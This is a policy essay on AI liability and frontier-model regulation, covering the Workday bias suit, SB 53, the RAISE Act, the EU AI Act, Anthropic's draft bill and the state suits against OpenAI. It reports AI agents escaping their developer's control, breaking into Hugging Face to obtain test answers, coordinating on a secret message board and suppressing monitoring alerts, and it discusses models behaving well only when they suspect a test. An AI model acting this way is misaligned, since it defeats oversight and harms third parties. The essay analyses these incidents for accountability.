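In May 2025 the judge let the age claim against Workday go ahead provisionally as a collective action, for which the bar is low (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims over age (HR Dive, 2026). In June she allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday denies the allegations, saying that its tools assess only qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

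No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. After more than three years, the parties are still arguing about whether the applicants can sue together. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to reject the proposed classes, which it says could include millions of people, and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the case concerns three features built by two companies, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age collective. Mills gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

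Workday has a serious point about configuration, because applicants rejected by an employer that uses the ranking feature were not subject to the same practice as those rejected by an employer that switched it off. But breaking up the group would probably end most of the claims. Disparate impact shows only across large numbers of applicants, and few people would pay experts to analyse millions of applications over one lost job. Claims Journal notes that there have been few such lawsuits, though surveys suggest that more than 80% of American employers use AI in hiring. Experts attribute the small number of lawsuits partly to the complexity of the cases and partly to applicants not knowing that software was involved.

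The notice and record-keeping rules in Colorado's new law could be more useful in court than they appear. A job applicant rejected there in 2027 should receive a description of what the software did, and can ask for its name, version and developer. The employer has to keep its compliance records for three years. The law also voids contracts that make the employer or the software supplier pay for the other's discrimination, so a supplier cannot use a contract to shift its liability to customers. An applicant in Mobley's position would still have to prove discrimination, but would know from the start whether the software had scored him.

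## Covering dangers that no product rule reaches

Hugging Face was only a bystander to the OpenAI tests that led to the July 2026 attack on its systems, whereas a rejected job applicant has at least dealt with the employer that used the software. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents took part in the intrusion, which lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents got into five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' other models, datasets or applications. It concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

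Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board while they worked on the test. Three outside researchers, two of them from the evaluation organisation METR, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating what went wrong. According to Axios, researchers think that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

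The rules on vehicles, medical devices, toys and hiring don't cover models that are not on sale and that nobody uses to make decisions about people. Criminal law is also a poor fit, because American computer crime statutes mostly apply to people who intend to break in, and OpenAI's staff had not told the agents to attack anyone. Hugging Face could sue for its own losses, but five datasets may not be worth a long lawsuit. A few jurisdictions have laws on frontier models that apply, at least in part, before a model goes on sale.

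### What counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

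- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

SB 53 requires a large developer to write and publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. The developer must also tell the state about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It may set its own thresholds, and no official has to approve them. Unlike the vetoed SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't require reasonable care or prohibit any release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of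 any company large enough to have these duties.

New York's legislature originally passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the act in December 2025, removed that prohibition and replaced most of the text with that of California's law, including its threshold. The act applies from January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and sets higher penalties for repeat violations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of American state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds the same pattern across the country, with the most demanding bills failing and the ones that became law mirroring what the industry already does.

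The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines without a casualty figure. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties and requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the duties.

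| | The developer must | It sets for itself | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | Its risk thresholds, tests and safeguards | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Much the same, with 72 hours to report | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | The level of risk it accepts, which the Commission can challenge | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

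In both states, the framework and model reports are mainly disclosure. A developer can publish an alarming test result and still release the model if its own framework allows it. EU officials see more than the public does, because signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office. The fines differ even more than the duties. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe the EU €600 million, several hundred times the American maximum for one violation.

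### The bill that Anthropic circulated

The United States has no federal equivalent, but Congress has several drafts. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that would create federal requirements for frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they introduced a version called the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic then quietly offered lawmakers its own draft, which leaked in October. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) gives the draft's main threshold. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its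 developer's controls. California uses the same numbers but doesn't require the danger to be imminent.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, describes how the draft bill would allow a model's release to be blocked. Independent evaluators would assess each company for catastrophic risk, but their findings alone would not stop a release. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to a federal court, and the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not similarly require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

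Requiring officials to go to court before banning a model is defensible. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch, and an official who could ban a model without going to court could use that power to punish a company for its politics. But a judge who owes no deference to any expert has to settle disputes about biology or computer security alone, and developers would bring the better-paid witnesses. The evaluators may not help much either, because they could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

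The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but not state laws on child safety. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that it is clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would remove. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft.

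### Would the attack have met the threshold?

In the attack on Hugging Face, models evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. SB 53 lists both, but the attack did far too little harm to meet the law's threshold, since nobody was injured and the known damage is nowhere near $1 billion.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by what could happen, though, so a small incident can still be evidence of one. Suppose each escape has a one in 1,000 chance of causing more than $1 billion of damage. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 escapes carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

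1 − 0.999⁸⁰ ≈ 7.7%

Using the same figures, a developer could call one in 1,000 immaterial and a prosecutor could call 7.7% material. SB 53 doesn't specify a probability or a way to count. Nobody knows the true chance, and most of the 80 escapes may have been trivial.

OpenAI may not even have had to report the attack as a critical safety incident. Two of the four kinds of incident, theft of model weights and loss of control, count only if somebody is killed or injured, and a third requires a catastrophic risk to have caused harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The secret message board might qualify, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and not their honesty. A later finding fits better. *California sues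 OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions OpenAI's report in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That was not a test, but a lawyer could still dispute whether it involved deception and how much the risk had risen.

OpenAI's framework could be a better basis for a case. SB 53 requires the framework to cover risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight, and a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. If OpenAI had promised to monitor every test but didn't monitor this one, that would be a violation regardless of the damage.

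The EU rules come closest to covering the attack itself. Signatories of the code must report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, regardless of the number of victims. But the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI could argue that its experimental models were still at that stage. The Commission could reply that the Act requires developers to assess risks arising from development. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, after the attack. Newsquawk, a financial news service, has relayed unconfirmed reports that OpenAI and Anthropic face formal EU investigations over agents that escaped.

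The power to block models under Anthropic's draft would have come too late to stop the attack. The attack was over in less than three days, and OpenAI didn't know about it for much of that time, so nobody could have asked a court for an order. To block the same models afterwards, the Commerce Department would have had to prove that they posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, with an attack on five datasets as its main evidence.

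### California sues under older law

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under two old, general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither law mentions AI or sets a threshold for casualties or damage.

The fraud part of the case relies on OpenAI's own promises. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight, yet it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. The court can compare OpenAI's conduct with its statements without deciding how safe an AI company has to be in general. A company that promised little would be harder to sue for deception,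 but SB 53 helps by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

To prove public nuisance, Bonta has to show a danger to the public, not just to one company. The complaint therefore lists other targets, including code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases with sensitive health information, and argues that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk. Courts disagree about how much nuisance law covers. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing the danger. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million nuisance award against the drug company Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it did not accept that nuisance law covered the marketing of a lawful product. Bonta has the more favourable precedent, and escaped agents are closer than paint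 to a traditional nuisance, such as fumes drifting onto a neighbour's land.

The state wants court orders that make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also asks for restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. There are two named defendants, so if the court treated each of 80 escapes as one violation, the penalty would be:

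80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

A sum this small would barely affect OpenAI. But judges have some discretion in how they count violations, and in deception cases they have sometimes counted each person who was misled. If a million Californians were misled, the same $2,500 for each would come to $2.5 billion per defendant. Court orders could matter more than either sum, because a judge could require isolated test environments and constant monitoring, and punish OpenAI for contempt if it did not comply.

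OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, among other steps. He is partly right about other labs, since Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also tried to attack outsiders in AISI's July test. But the argument could hurt OpenAI as a legal defence, because foreseeability is central to Bonta's case and, under the general duty in American workplace law, a hazard that an industry knows about is a recognised hazard.

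The suit may also reveal facts that no frontier law made public. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. A court can order OpenAI to produce more. But a trial will take years, and developers will have replaced the models in the case many times by then.

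### Florida sues over a product

Florida had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a co-defendant. According to PPC Land (2026), its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and the state seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure. Announcing the suit, the Florida Attorney General accused OpenAI and Altman of ignoring safety warnings, putting children at great risk and letting a dangerous product reach millions of Floridians. By November, at least eight states were suing over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to Boone.

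Both suits claim deception and public nuisance, and both allege that OpenAI put growth before safety. But Florida can also use product law, because ChatGPT is on the market and the alleged victims used it. Under strict liability, a seller can owe compensation for a defective product even if the seller was careful. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product in this sense, though a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims against Character.AI to proceed in 2025. A strict liability claim would hardly work for Hugging Face, which was attacked by models that OpenAI had not sold to anyone.

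Florida has a harder time proving causation than California. When a chatbot encourages a person to hurt himself, a jury has to decide how much the conversation contributed compared with his illness, his family and everything else in his life. In California's case, nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the state has to argue about whether one bad week in a company's testing endangers the public.

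### How far outsiders can check a safety claim

Lawsuits and incident reports come after something has gone wrong. To prevent a catastrophe, someone has to check a developer's safety claims beforehand, and a review from October 2026 gives an idea of how well this works.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is in effect a safety case. It argues in eight main claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Two of these claims are that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, and that a severe hidden misalignment, present in everything a model does, is very unlikely. Four lines of evidence support the second claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic deliberately designed training to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the models in question, and tests of their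 behaviour. Anthropic judges that each line alone shows such misalignment to be only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion that it is very unlikely depends on combining them.

Suppose each of the four lines of evidence would wrongly reassure Anthropic 30% of the time. If the errors were independent, all four would be wrong about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). But if the errors had the same cause, all four could be wrong nearly 30% of the time. One such cause might be models behaving well whenever they suspect a test, since this could distort the tests of earlier models as well as current ones. Anthropic lists more widespread awareness of tests among the report's limitations.

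Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

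The reviewers agreed with the conclusion but not with much of the reasoning. They relied on the argument that a model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe for now, even if its aims are badly wrong. That argument will not last, because it weakens with each more capable model, and the conclusion would then depend on the rest of the reasoning.

The conditions of the review also fell far short of what a law would need. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and METR says Anthropic's comments led to only minor changes and changed none of the conclusions. But a company that received a worse review might have used its veto without the public knowing.

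METR had much more access when it reviewed a different section in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers the danger that AI will speed up AI research itself. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it also found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A law like SB 53 holds a company to its framework, so such disagreements could decide whether the company broke the law. At present the company makes that judgement first, and outsiders find out months later, if at all.

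Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, doubts that the field is ready for formal audits. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Companies also don't usually make structured, standardised claims that others could verify or refute. According to Newsquawk, the Trump administration's AI task force has nonetheless agreed to set a deadline at the end of the month for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

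Auditors could still do useful work if the law required them to answer narrower questions. Although they cannot establish that a model has no hidden aims, they can establish whether a company cut its test machines off from the internet, whether anyone was watching, how many times agents got out and how long the staff took to notice. A regulator would have learned more about OpenAI in June 2026 from any of these facts than it did from a general assurance.

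### Everyday harms and home-made standards

Critics of frontier laws say that these laws prepare for imaginary disasters and neglect harm that people already suffer. The definitions do exclude many such harms. SB 53 counts only damage from a single incident, so software that tricked 300,000 people out of $5,000 each in separate conversations would probably not qualify, even though the losses would total $1.5 billion. A chatbot that contributed to 60 separate deaths would not qualify either. An unfair hiring tool is excluded however many people it affects.

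But a law doesn't have to cover everything. Regulators and courts already deal, however imperfectly, with defective toys, biased hiring and dangerous medical software, and the states suing over ChatGPT didn't need a frontier law to do so. Almost nobody, though, had the job of preventing a model from helping with a biological weapon. A narrow law on catastrophes doesn't harm people with everyday complaints as long as it leaves their remedies alone, which is why the clauses on overriding state law matter so much. The exceptions for child safety in the FRONTIER Act and in Anthropic's draft would leave much of the law on chatbots in place. But Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk, and Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder than it is now for any court to restrict frontier development.

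The attack on Hugging Face suggests that the worst gap is in covering medium-sized harms. The attack was too small for the laws on catastrophe, and the rules for products and decisions did not apply to it. Medium-sized harms will also provide most of the evidence, since a regulator may see dozens of escapes before it sees a disaster.

Letting companies write their own standards is harder to defend. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that a person will watch every test of a model with hacking skills, while another promises only "appropriate monitoring". If both leave a test unwatched over a weekend, only the first has clearly broken its framework. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. Competition for customers and staff may push companies toward firmer commitments, and public criticism of a weak framework has some effect, but neither is much of a substitute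 for a minimum standard set by someone else.

The usual defence, that legislators don't know what the standards should be, is fair for dangerous abilities. It is much weaker for containment, because the events of 2026 have shown fairly plainly what goes wrong. A legislature could already write a rule like this one:

- If a developer's model gains access to an outsider's computer without permission, the developer must tell the regulator and the owner within 72 hours of the event, whatever the damage.

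Regulators could apply the rule without a theory of misalignment or an estimate of a billion dollars. It would have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. The 72 hours run from the event, not from when the company finds out, so a developer that doesn't monitor its tests would break the rule by default. A company could still hide an escape that nobody else noticed, so inspectors would need access to its logs, and perhaps the right to stage an escape and time how long the staff take to catch it.

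Such a rule will also need revision as agents change. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a federal law overriding state safety laws should at least set up a system "that can evolve in time". Anthropic's draft would have frozen the standards in 2026, when developers were still learning how their models had escaped.
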